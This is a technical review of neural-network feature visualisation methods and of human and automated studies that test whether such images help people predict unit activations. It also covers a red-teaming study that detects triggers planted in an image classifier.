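When an image is optimised with a weak prior, most of its content comes from the unit, but the network may process it in a way it never processes photographs. A strong prior makes the image closer to what the network encounters in use, but may also supply part of the picture. The similarity check is good at detecting processing that differs from that of photographs, but it can barely detect content supplied by the prior.

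### Searching inside an image generator

The method that searches through a generator's code of 4,096 numbers comes from Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. If G is the generator, y the code and a the unit's activation, the method maximises

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖.

Gradient ascent changes only the parameters, which here are the code. A small penalty (λ = 0.005) discourages extreme codes, and the software also keeps each entry of the code within the range usual for photographs.

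The generator learned to rebuild photographs from the activations they produced in a late layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. A competing network learned to distinguish the rebuilt images from real ones, which pushed the generator towards realism. Because the generator's input codes are late-layer activations, they represent whole objects and scenes. When Nguyen and colleagues used generators built on CaffeNet's earlier layers, they got repeated fragments instead of coherent objects.

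According to the causal argument, if grass appears in an image synthesised for a lawn mower unit, the unit probably responds to grass. This inference is reasonable when the parameters are pixels, but a generator may add grass under a mower even if the unit doesn't respond to grass, just as it may add a branch under a bird.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the generator contributes. They trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, half of them with ordinary photographs and half with altered ones. For one network they cut the altered photographs into quarters and reassembled them in random order, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. They then optimised images for all three networks with the same generator. The images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary classes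 often looked natural. So the generator can depart from natural layout, colour and sharpness when doing so activates the unit more strongly.

The result is weaker evidence about the grass. Those networks had to distinguish altered photographs from ordinary ones, which strongly favoured units that respond to the alterations. If a unit is indifferent to grass, the generator's biases determine whether grass appears. A closer test would be to train a network on mowers pasted onto random backgrounds and check whether grass still appears in the images optimised for its mower unit.

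Another experiment examined the opposite problem, images that looked worse than expected. The images for "school bus" often showed a bus off to one side, and only 2% of the training photographs showed a bus in a standard view. Nguyen and colleagues moved the standard-view photographs into a separate class and trained a new network. The images for the new class showed entire buses with wheels and windows, so the earlier, untidy images seem to have reflected what the unit had learned.

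Still, the generator drew faces badly, so a missing face is weak evidence about what a unit detects. Image quality also fell as the network under study became less like CaffeNet. It was lower for InceptionV1 and lower still for ResNet50, though weaker gradients in these deeper networks could also explain this. Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings for image quality, the practice Crook objected to. They found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated the unit.

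### VITAL: matching photographs instead of maximising

VITAL uses photographs directly rather than through a generator. Görgün and colleagues wanted to get rid of the repeated patterns that fill many optimised images. In a photograph, a channel for dog eyes is active at a few positions, whereas gradient ascent may make it active nearly everywhere. VITAL therefore adjusts the image until each channel has about the same spread of activations as it has in photographs:

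1. Choose 50 reference images. For a class unit, these are random photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, they are the patches of photographs that activate it most, each from a different photograph.
2. Run the references through the network, sort each channel's activations from lowest to highest, and average the sorted lists.
3. Rank the same channel's activations for the current image, and give each position the reference value of the same rank as its target.
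4. Change the image to reduce the squared differences between activations and targets, added up over several layers.

Suppose a channel has the activations (6, 1, 5, 2) at four positions, and the average sorted list for the references is (0, 0, 1, 4). The targets are then (4, 0, 1, 0). The highest activation should fall from 6 to 4 and the second highest from 5 to 1, which removes a repetition that photographs do not have.

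Sorting discards positions, so the objective controls how much of each feature the image contains but not where it appears. Görgün and colleagues attribute lost local detail and unrealistic structure, for example in an image of a Persian cat, to the objective. People also found complex scenes, such as an ambulance, harder to interpret.

VITAL images did far better on the classification test that MACO and Fourier images mostly failed. The table gives the percentage of images that each model assigned to the intended class.

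| Network | Same network, VITAL | CLIP, VITAL | CLIP, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 99.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 100.0 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 99.9 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 99.8 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 89.6 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

MACO's best result with CLIP was 17.5%. For ResNet50, VITAL also had a much better FID than MACO (58.8 against 360.7, where lower is better). That comparison favours VITAL because the FID calculation uses ResNet50's own activations, which VITAL's objective is to match.

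CLIP provides a fairer test, as the results for an older method called DeepInversion show. DeepInversion maximises the class score while also matching feature statistics. For ResNet50, it had an even better FID than VITAL (35.8), and the network classified every image as intended, but CLIP recognised only 29.9% of them. An image can therefore do well on both measures for the network under study without another network recognising it.

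Görgün and colleagues compared optimised images for 90 units inside ResNet50 with the 50 photographs that most activate each unit. The probability that an optimised image activated the unit more strongly than one of these photographs did was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for Fourier and 0.26 for MACO. The last two figures are odd, since both methods optimise for high activations, and Geirhos and colleagues found that optimised images activate units of the same network far more than photographs do. The Fourier and MACO runs may have gone badly, in which case VITAL's lead over well-tuned versions would be smaller.

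### VITAL's two user studies

In the first study, 58 participants did three tasks. They rated how well images for ten classes matched the class names, rated how well images for ten inner units matched photographs that activate those units, and described images in their own words. Software scored each description by its similarity in meaning to the class name. VITAL's images scored best on all three tasks. On the description task, their median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'.

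The second task favours VITAL because the method builds its images to resemble such photographs. The other two tasks measure whether people can recognise the class. That matters for a method meant to produce images people can understand, but a photograph of the class would also score well without revealing anything about the unit.

The second study, with 42 participants, used Zimmermann and colleagues' task of choosing between two partly covered copies of a photograph. It is more relevant because the unit's activations determine which copy is the right answer.

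| Units | VITAL | DeepInversion | MACO | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four class units | 100% | 100% | 92.9% | 90.5% |
| Nine inner units | 95.2% | not applicable | 88.9% | 87.3% |

The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for the class units and 126 for the inner units. If those counts are right, VITAL led MACO by three answers on the class units and eight on the inner units. The direction agrees with the other results, but nine inner units is a small sample. The comparison also covers only the methods, so it does not show how well people would have done without any images.

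### How far VITAL depends on its reference photographs

VITAL's objective for a class unit does not include the class score. The image depends on the photographs that people labelled with the class and on the layers below the unit. If somebody changed the weights of the "banana" unit so that it responded to school buses, VITAL would still produce a banana. The image therefore cannot refute an interpretation of the unit, and at best illustrates one already given by the labels. Classifying the finished image does test the unit, but a photograph could be used for the same test.

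A unit inside the network influences the result more, because it determines both the reference patches and the relevance estimates that weight their activations.

Görgün and colleagues tested how the reference photographs affect the optimised images by adding photographs of other classes to the set. With 5, 10 and 20 added, the share of optimised images that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%. ResNet50 still assigned at least 99.8% of them to the intended class. The team stresses that the decline is gradual. The results also show that the visible content follows the photographs even where ResNet50's classification hardly changes.

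Görgün and colleagues also applied the relevance estimates to class units. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighted image concentrated on the cap and its colour and left out parts such as the stem. They describe this as a trade-off, since people find a whole mushroom easier to understand but the weighted image is more faithful to what the network uses. Their main results for class units use the unweighted version, so those images are easier to recognise but less faithful to the network.

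VITAL can separate the facets of a polysemantic unit by clustering the reference patches and making one image per cluster. For one channel it produced images of a mattress and a racing car, and for another, a burrito and a dog's body. These images are a convenient summary of the photographs, but they cannot show a facet that the photographs lack.

The similarity check would therefore be a poor test of VITAL. The method makes an image's activations in several layers more like those of photographs, which is close to what the check measures. A good score would therefore be weak evidence that the image explains the unit.

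### Natural images reweighted by activation

All these methods produce individual images. Zhou and colleagues propose to interpret a unit through a whole distribution of images, which makes the influence of the prior explicit. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images, and s(x) the unit's activation. They look for a distribution q with two properties. Its average activation must reach a chosen level m, and it must otherwise stay as close as possible to p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

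KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)),

which is zero if the distributions are the same and grows as q favours images that are rare under p. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is larger when m is higher. The exponential arises because, at the optimum, moving a little probability from one image to another must change the divergence and the average activation in a fixed ratio. That ratio is β, so log(q/p) has to equal βs plus a constant.

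In an invented example, a unit distinguishes three types of image. Scenes without tennis have probability 0.90 and activation 0, empty tennis courts have probability 0.09 and activation 1, and close-ups of tennis balls have probability 0.01 and activation 3. For β = 2, the unnormalised weights are

- 0.90 × e⁰ = 0.90
- 0.09 × e² ≈ 0.67
- 0.01 × e⁶ ≈ 4.03.

They add up to about 5.60, so the rarest type rises from a probability of 0.01 to 4.03/5.60, or about 0.72.

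| β | No tennis | Courts | Balls | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 2.92 |

As β grows, only the most activating type remains, much as gradient ascent optimises towards a single best image. Smaller values also keep the courts, which activate the unit only moderately.

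A cruder approach would keep only the images whose activation is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, courts have a probability of 0.9 and balls 0.1, the average activation is 1.2, and the KL divergence is 2.30. Reweighting with β ≈ 1.39 reaches the same average with a divergence of 1.02. Thresholds are also abrupt, since raising this one from just below 1 to just above it would remove every court at once. Zhou and colleagues prove that, at the same average activation, reweighting never has a larger divergence than a threshold.

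The reweighted version has a smaller divergence, but 47% of its images show no tennis and leave the unit inactive, because such images are so common to begin with. Closeness to natural images helps people recognise what they see, but it does not guarantee that each image is informative about the unit.

Reweighting also leaves correlations in place. The factor exp(βs(x)) depends only on the activation, so two images with the same activation keep their relative probabilities. If nine out of ten close-ups of balls also show part of a court, and the court doesn't affect the activation, nine out of ten will still show it after reweighting. Like dataset examples, the reweighted distribution shows what natural images look like when the unit is active, but not which part of them activates it.

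### Sampling with EnergyDPS

Nobody can list all natural images with their probabilities, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, it produces new images that roughly follow the distribution of its training photographs. The team's sampler, EnergyDPS, adds a push from the unit at every step:

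1. From the current noisy image xᵢ, predict the finished image x̂₀.
2. Run x̂₀ through the vision model and read off the activation s(x̂₀).
3. Carry out the usual denoising step.
4. Add ζβ∇s(x̂₀), where ζ is a step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to xᵢ.

This only approximates the formula. Exact sampling would require the reweighted distribution at every noise level, which nobody can compute in general, so the method uses the predicted image as a stand-in. The software also switches the push off once the activation passes a cap. In a two-dimensional toy problem with a known p, samples from EnergyDPS stayed closer to p than those from the alternatives at the same average activation. The same comparison can't be made for real images because their p is unknown.

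For the 100 DINOv3 features that people rated, EnergyDPS reached an average activation of 16.2 and MACO 16.5. On one automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58 and MACO 0.42, and on another 6.8 and 4.5. Two language models, using the same scale as the people, also gave EnergyDPS higher ratings. The four human raters favoured EnergyDPS too, but much of the difference came from one person, whose average was 3.57 for EnergyDPS and 1.02 for MACO. The other three rated EnergyDPS 0.13 to 0.42 points higher.

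A diffusion model can produce recognisable images without guidance from any unit, so clear images could be due to the prior. One comparison suggests that the units contribute too. Zhou and colleagues used the same sampler on 100 randomly chosen neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder features, and GPT-5.4 rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a common concept. The ratings passed the team's threshold for 74% of the features but only 28% of the neurons. Since the prior was the same in both cases, the difference must come from the units, although only one language model rated the images.

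When Zhou and colleagues replaced their prior, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on 70,000 faces, the first quality measure fell from 0.58 to 0.48, but the second barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. A model trained only on faces can hardly draw tennis balls or wings, so a measure that barely changes after this replacement is weak evidence that the images show what the features respond to. They conclude that such images must always be interpreted relative to the chosen prior, and warn that a prior based on natural images can hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

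Even with this prior, images that strongly activate a feature are unlike ordinary samples. Feature 81, whose images suggest a heart shape, had an average activation of 0.001 on samples drawn without any push towards activating it. As the push raised that average to 6, 10 and 16, a measure of distance from ordinary samples rose from 0.3 to 30, 49 and 65.

In a further experiment, the team added a second push, towards images that CLIP matched with a description of a great white shark. As it took effect, the content of the images changed greatly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. A push towards the pixels of a particular picture had a similar effect. Natural-looking images with quite different content can therefore activate the same feature about equally, and which of them the search produces depends partly on what else guides it.

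One DINOv3 feature is a real counterpart to the invented tennis example. Its samples at low activations showed green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often without a ball. Those at high activations consistently showed a tennis ball, with more varied surroundings. An image optimised for the highest activation would probably have shown only the ball. But the courts might appear because the feature responds to them, or because the diffusion model has learned that tennis balls and courts go together. Painting out the lines and green surface in the low-activation samples, and measuring how far the activation falls, would help distinguish these explanations.

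## How well people predict a unit from its visualisations

Zhou and colleagues asked raters how clear a set of images was, which measured whether people thought they recognised a common subject, not whether they were right about the unit. Prediction is a fairer test. Someone who has correctly interpreted a unit from an optimised image should be able to judge which of two new photographs will activate it more. The unit's activations determine the right answer, regardless of how the optimised image looks.

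A viewer can correctly predict how a unit will respond even if they misinterpret what it detects. For example, if a unit responds to eyes but a viewer thinks it detects dog faces, they will still choose correctly between a photograph of a dog and one of a bus. The conclusions we can draw from a prediction test therefore depend on how the two photographs differ.

A wrong prediction can have two causes. The optimised image may be misleading, so even a viewer who describes it perfectly will predict wrongly. For example, Geirhos and colleagues produced an image of a doughnut for a unit that responds to feathers in photographs. Or the image may show the right thing but the viewer may misread it, for instance by taking the comb-like lines around a curve for fur. Zhou and colleagues make a similar distinction between "mechanistically unfaithful" and "perceptually uninterpretable" images. A misleading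 image needs a different objective or parametrisation, while a misread one may only need a clearer rendering or a more practised viewer.

Low accuracy alone doesn't show whether an image misled people or they couldn't make sense of it, but agreement between viewers gives a hint. Most viewers should give the same wrong answer if the image is misleading, and they should disagree if they can't make sense of it.

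### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people can predict the activations of channels in InceptionV1. In the main version of the task, one side of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly activate a channel, and the other showed nine that activate it least. Between them were two photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's activation range. Participants chose the photograph they thought activated the channel strongly, then learned whether they were right. The reference images were either optimised with the method from *Feature Visualization* or photographs, which the team included as a simple baseline.

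In the first experiment, 10 participants were right 82% ± 4% of the time with optimised images and 92% ± 2% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. (The margins in this study and the next are two standard errors.) Without references they were close to chance, so the optimised images did help. When participants answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images.

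The second experiment had 23 participants and varied their expertise and the number of reference images they saw. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than lay people (p = 0.44). With a single reference image, accuracy was 65% ± 5% for optimised images and 73% ± 4% for photographs. With the full set of references, accuracy was again 91% for photographs, but 72% for optimised images, ten points lower than in the first experiment. Participants were more accurate with photographs in both experiments, but the accuracy to expect from optimised images is less certain than either experiment's margin of error suggests.

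Critics had also suspected that researchers publish unusually clear examples. Borowski and colleagues compared channels selected for being easy to interpret with randomly chosen ones and found only a small, statistically insignificant difference. With so few participants, they could have missed a moderate difference.

Photographs had a built-in advantage in this task. The two photographs to choose between were extreme cases, so the reference photographs shared with them whatever usually appears alongside the feature that activates the unit. Nine dog faces would lead a participant to the right answer about an eye unit without revealing that only the eye matters. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanation methods are mainly meant to explain how networks treat natural images. That is a good reason to use photographs in the test, but correctly choosing between a dog and a bus is little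 evidence that a participant knows what causes the unit to respond.

### Covering part of a photograph

Reviewers and audiences raised this point, and several of the same researchers designed a second study around it. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues took photographs that strongly activate a unit and made two copies of each, with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covering a different part. The square was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Both copies come from the same photograph, so knowing only that the unit responds to pictures of dogs doesn't help participants choose.

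The study had 323 online participants and two experts, who were its lead authors. In the main experiment, 50 online participants saw each of five kinds of reference. The mixed set contained five photographs and four optimised images. The blurred photographs were sharp only in the patch that most affected the unit.

| Reference images | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% ± 4% | 69% ± 5% |
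| Photographs | 67% ± 3% | 73% ± 3% |
| Mixed | 67% ± 3% | 68% ± 4% |
| Blurred photographs | 66% ± 3% | 70% ± 4% |
| None | 60% ± 3% | 62% ± 3% |

All four kinds of reference were significantly better than none for the online participants, but no kind was significantly better than another. Even without references people beat the 50% expected from guessing, because covering something prominent usually matters more than covering the background. Simple rules that ignore the unit do slightly better still:

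- Choosing the copy that hides less of the main object was right 63% of the time.
- Choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area was also right 63% of the time.
- Choosing the copy whose square covers the area people are less likely to look at was right 61% of the time.
- Choosing the copy with the centre left visible was right only 49% of the time.

Optimised images therefore added about seven points to what people could guess from the photograph alone, and four to the best simple rule.

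People predicted no better with optimised images than with photographs, so for this task either optimised images don't isolate causes, people can't read them, or both. Low agreement between participants suggests that difficulty reading the images is part of the problem. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.14 among people who had seen optimised images, 0.33 among those who had seen photographs and 0.28 among those who had seen no references. If optimised images had consistently pointed to the wrong part of the photograph, their viewers should have agreed more. This evidence is indirect, since kappa is also low when people guess.

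The task is also limited because a square of fixed size may cover only part of what drives the unit, and because the two squares had similar effects on some trials. Accuracy tended to be higher when the effects differed more. Still, the task has become a common way to compare methods, and the user studies in MACO and VITAL used it.

### Larger and newer models

All of these results concern InceptionV1. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied the earlier task with two whole photographs to nine models. The models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million. The study covered 767 units, with about 30 people judging each, and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed every quality check.

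For all nine models, participants scored around 80% with photographs and less with optimised images. No model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, so the network used for many of the classic results was a favourable case. Participants also tended to score lower with optimised images from more accurate classifiers.

Some of that decline may come from the recipe. Researchers had developed it mostly on InceptionV1 and had no generally accepted version for vision transformers. The team adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each unit, but left the other settings unchanged. But the scores with photographs, which don't depend on the recipe, didn't improve with larger models or datasets either.

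Optimised images were significantly more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50, which supports the idea that fine patterns make optimised images hard to read. Even for the resistant network, photographs were far more helpful than optimised images.

### Replacing the participants with a similarity model

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, the model of human similarity judgements that Karantzas and colleagues used for monkey neurons. For each of the two photographs q, the method computes

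Δ(q) = (average similarity to the strongly activating references) − (average similarity to the weakly activating ones).

The estimated probability of a correct choice is then

p = σ(α[Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)]),

where q₊ is the photograph that activates the unit strongly, q₋ is the other one, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets how sharply p responds to the difference. Averaging p over 20 pairs of photographs gives the unit's score.

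The scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. The researchers estimated that noise in the human data would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. They then used the scores to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in two networks. A new group of 236 participants did better on the easy units, and worse on the hard ones, than earlier participants had done on random units.

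They could then score over 70 million units in 835 models, using photographs as references. InceptionV1 scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower (correlation −0.54). While a ResNet-50 was learning, its score rose steeply during the first pass through the training images, then fell as its accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that networks first learn simple features, such as colours, and later replace them with features that are harder to recognise. In an exploratory comparison, sparse autoencoders did not systematically improve the score of the layer they were trained on. So although other teams obtained clearer optimised images for sparse autoencoder features, that clarity may not help with this kind of prediction.

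DreamSim's close match with human accuracy is also a reason to doubt that the task tests whether people understand the unit. DreamSim only measures how similar two pictures look. If that reproduces people's results almost as well as the noise allows, people may also succeed by matching similar pictures, without any idea of what activates the unit.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another shortcut. They repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry little information about it. Accuracy was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, rather than the expected 50%, because people could rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. Three participants in the 2020 study had already said that those references were important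 to their choices.

The shortcut affects comparisons between models. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%. But the transformer's score is about 27 points above its new baseline, while ResNet-50's is about 23 points above its own, so small differences in the earlier rankings mean little.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. Participants studied a MACO image of a sparse autoencoder feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heat maps showing where in each photograph it is active. They then either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers 377 participants and features from six vision transformers.

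On the clicking task, where 50 is chance and 100 is best, a transformer trained in the usual way to classify ImageNet images scored 86. The four general-purpose models of similar size scored lower, with CLIP and DINOv3 at about 80 and SigLIP and DINOv2 at 71. Features that were active in small, well-defined areas tended to be easier to understand. Classification accuracy was not significantly related to the clicking scores, but six models are too few for this to contradict the negative correlation across 835 models.

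Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, although their clicks were least accurate for that model and their descriptions agreed least with one another. Confidence is therefore a poor sign that someone has read a visualisation correctly. Colin and colleagues scored descriptions by their similarity to patches of the most activating photographs, so a description could score well by naming something that merely appears alongside what activates the unit. Every participant saw all three kinds of material, so we cannot tell from the results how much the optimised image contributed.

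### Triggers planted in a network

In all of these studies, the researchers knew the unit's activations but not the correct interpretation. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, created cases in which they knew the answer. They retrained a ResNet-50 on data that they had partly altered, so that 12 chosen triggers would make it give a particular wrong answer. The triggers were of three types:

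- patches pasted into the picture, such as a smiley face that makes the network answer "bullfrog"
- styles applied to the whole picture, such as elephant skin, which makes it answer "ice cream"
- objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as a fork, which makes it answer "cicada".

The team then used nine methods to produce images meant to reveal each trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trigger and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

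On average, people identified no more than half of the triggers with any single method. The parametrisation made a large difference. Images optimised for the affected class with a coordinate network were among the most helpful, but there was no convincing evidence that images optimised for the same class with the Fourier parametrisation worked. Casper and colleagues don't explain the gap. The coordinate network's smooth, boldly coloured shapes may suit triggers such as a green star or a clownfish. Optimising images for ten inner units that strongly influence the class was less effective than optimising for the class itself, perhaps because many of those units respond to things unrelated to the trigger.

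For pasted patches, optimisation has an advantage that the earlier studies could not show. An ordinary photograph collection contains no wolves with a strawberry pasted on them, so the most activating photographs for "goose" would not reveal that this combination makes the network classify the image as "goose". Even on pictures that contained the trigger, most of the 16 attribution methods that Casper and colleagues tried were hardly better at marking the patch than an edge detector.

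Known triggers also help to show whether a wrong answer came from a misleading image or from misreading an informative one. Casper and colleagues gave the same multiple-choice questions to CLIP, and people did better. When people identified a trigger that CLIP missed, the image contained enough information and CLIP misread it. No method enabled people to recognise the style triggers, and the cause is unclear. The images may have failed to show the style, or shown it in a form that people could not recognise.

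A competition the following year improved on the previous best result of 49%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the new record came from training an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. The organisers also challenged entrants to find four secret triggers by any means. Two of the five teams found all four. One used the generator, and the other tested the network's sensitivity to concepts named in words, without optimising any images. A third team, which optimised pixels directly with weak priors, identified the spoon, the carrot and the chair but guessed "Christmas tree" for the fourth trigger, a potted plant.

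That team had noticed that images made by maximising the class score tend to show ordinary members of the class and not the planted trigger. An image of a bullfrog correctly shows what activates the "bullfrog" unit, but nobody could tell from it that a smiley face does too. People can therefore read a faithful image correctly and still be unable to predict the network's mistakes.

Finding planted triggers may be easier than finding real faults, because networks tend to learn planted associations very strongly. Participants also knew from the multiple-choice options what kinds of thing to look for. Casper and colleagues' results are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how often people would find an unknown fault.

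### Extreme activations, brief viewing and combined evidence

Borowski and colleagues used photographs with extreme activations to make the two-photograph task as easy as possible, but defenders of optimised images can object that such activations are unlike most of what a network encounters. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested less extreme photographs on two networks. They took the photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, with a matching change at the bottom, and kept the references the same. Accuracy dropped sharply with reference photographs and fell close to chance with optimised images.

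The harder task would be unfair if moderate activations came from a different facet than the one in the references. The team argues against this because the distribution of activations has a single smooth hump, with no separate peak at high values. But two facets with overlapping activations could also produce a single hump, so the check doesn't rule this out for polysemantic units.

The objection that participants viewed the images too briefly is stronger. Online participants in the 2021 study spent about seven seconds on each choice with optimised images, whereas Cammarata and colleagues spent months on the curve detectors. Expertise alone made little difference, since the two researchers who had designed the task reached only 69% with optimised images. But they also judged many units in succession, and none of these studies let people examine one unit at length. The team that found three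 of the four secret triggers had much more time, although it may have relied on more than its optimised images. A direct test would be to give people an hour with a single unit before they make predictions.

Researchers rarely rely on optimised images alone, and most often combine them with photographs. The 2021 study tested this combination and found no benefit. Online participants scored 67% with both kinds of image, the same as with either kind alone. The experts scored 68%, five points lower than with photographs alone. The mixed set contained only nine images, so participants saw fewer of each kind. In the study of planted triggers, people who saw the images from all nine methods did best, but their lead was not statistically significant.

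These results are evidence against the idea that adding a few photographs makes optimised images much more informative. They are less relevant to the case for the curve detectors, which also relied on drawn curves and the network's weights. Participants in the mixed condition could compare the pictures they had but couldn't make a new one to test a guess.

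## Testing an interpretation with images generated from its description

A researcher can also test a guess about what a unit detects with a text-to-image model, which generates images from a written prompt. If the guess is "steam trains", the researcher generates a batch of images of steam trains and measures how strongly they activate the unit. The text-to-image model never receives the unit's gradient, so it can't adjust the images to activate the unit more strongly.

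A high activation on images generated from a description is stronger evidence for an interpretation than a high activation on an optimised image, because gradient ascent usually reaches a high activation whether or not the interpretation is right. Generated pictures of steam trains will strongly activate a unit only if it responds to steam trains, or to something the image generator tends to include with them. If accurate pictures of steam trains leave the unit inactive, the interpretation that it detects steam trains is wrong, however convincing the optimised images looked.

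However, the test covers only what someone has described. Nobody would have thought to ask for comb-like lines on a curve before optimised images showed them. The test also only samples pictures, so it can miss exceptions that restricted optimisation would search for. Even if all 15 pictures in a batch activate the unit, the failure rate could still be as high as 18%, since a unit with that rate would pass all 15 about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

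### Comparing generated images with photographs

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned this idea into a scoring method. They generate images from a description and compare the unit's activations for these images with its activations for control photographs of many different subjects. One score, the AUC, is the share of all pairs of a generated image and a photograph in which the generated image activates the unit more. It is about 0.5 for a description unrelated to the unit and 1 for a perfect separation. The other score is

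(mean for generated images − mean for photographs) / standard deviation for photographs.

Kopf and colleagues tested the method on 50 class units in each of four classifiers, including InceptionV1. Images generated from the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random class names. The generated images activated the class units only slightly more than photographs of the same class did. This is reassuring because networks process optimised images very differently from photographs, but the comparison did not cover the layers below the class units.

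Class names are an easy case because they describe objects that a text-to-image model can draw. For units inside the networks, one older labelling method produced descriptions such as "white areas" and "similar patterns". Its average AUC was below 0.65 on every network. The descriptions may be wrong, or the text-to-image model may have been unable to draw them. Kopf and colleagues accept this limitation but point out that a good explanation should be easy to understand.

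### Describing monkey neurons in words

*Letting the neural code speak* applied the approach to neurons in V1 and V4 of macaque monkeys. The responses came from a model and not from the animals. Networks trained on earlier recordings predicted how each neuron would respond, and no monkey saw a generated image. The study kept the neurons that the networks predicted well, which were 438 in V1 (84% of those recorded) and 205 in V4 (52%). For each neuron, the procedure was as follows:

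1. Predict the response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and pick the 15 most activating and 15 least activating.
2. Have the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro write a caption for each photograph, detailed enough for someone to redraw it.
3. Give Gemini the 15 captions from one end of the range and ask for a short hypothesis about what they share. The prompt asks for concrete visual terms, such as a dark, shiny ball with a bright highlight instead of "an eye".
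4. Have Gemini write 15 prompts that fit the hypothesis but vary whatever it treats as unimportant, and have the text-to-image model Imagen 4.0 draw them.
5. Rotate each picture to many angles, shift it by up to 1.5% and rescale it by up to 10%, and keep the version with the most extreme predicted response.
6. Rank that response among the responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

The study used captions because language models compare many texts more reliably than many pictures. Gemini wrote each hypothesis once and couldn't revise it after seeing the neuron's response to the new pictures. As a control, the study applied the same rotations, shifts and rescaling to unrelated photographs. The table gives the percentage of neurons that reached each threshold. The rows on suppression leave out neurons that respond strongly to only a few images.

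| Area and hypothesis | Threshold | Generated images | Unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, what activates | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4, what activates | Above the 99th percentile | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4, what suppresses | Below the 5th percentile | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V1, what activates | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1, what activates | Above the 99th percentile | 80.6 | 0.7 |
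| V1, what suppresses | Below the 5th percentile | 56.6 | 23.5 |

The two columns of percentages may not be fully comparable. The study counts a neuron as a success if its best generated image passes the threshold. The best of 15 random photographs would pass the 95th percentile for about 54% of neurons by chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without rotation. The reported 8.8% is far lower, so the control apparently did not use the best of 15 photographs. At the 99th percentile, 14% of neurons would pass by chance, or somewhat more with rotation. That is far below 84.4%, so the hypotheses seem to contain real information about the neurons.

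The thresholds are also lenient. If an image scores at the 95th percentile of 1.2 million photographs, 60,000 of those photographs activate the neuron more strongly. According to the study, its generated images may activate the neuron less than the 15 photographs behind each hypothesis. Step 5 tries a full circle of rotations, so a hypothesis with the wrong angle could still pass.

Gemini, Imagen and the networks that predict the responses all learned from similar collections of photographs, so their outputs may be consistent for familiar objects even if the interpretation of the neuron is wrong. The unrelated photographs partly address this problem, since they came from ImageNet and went through the same predictive networks. The study suggests repeating the test with scientific images or artworks, and showing the generated images to the animals.

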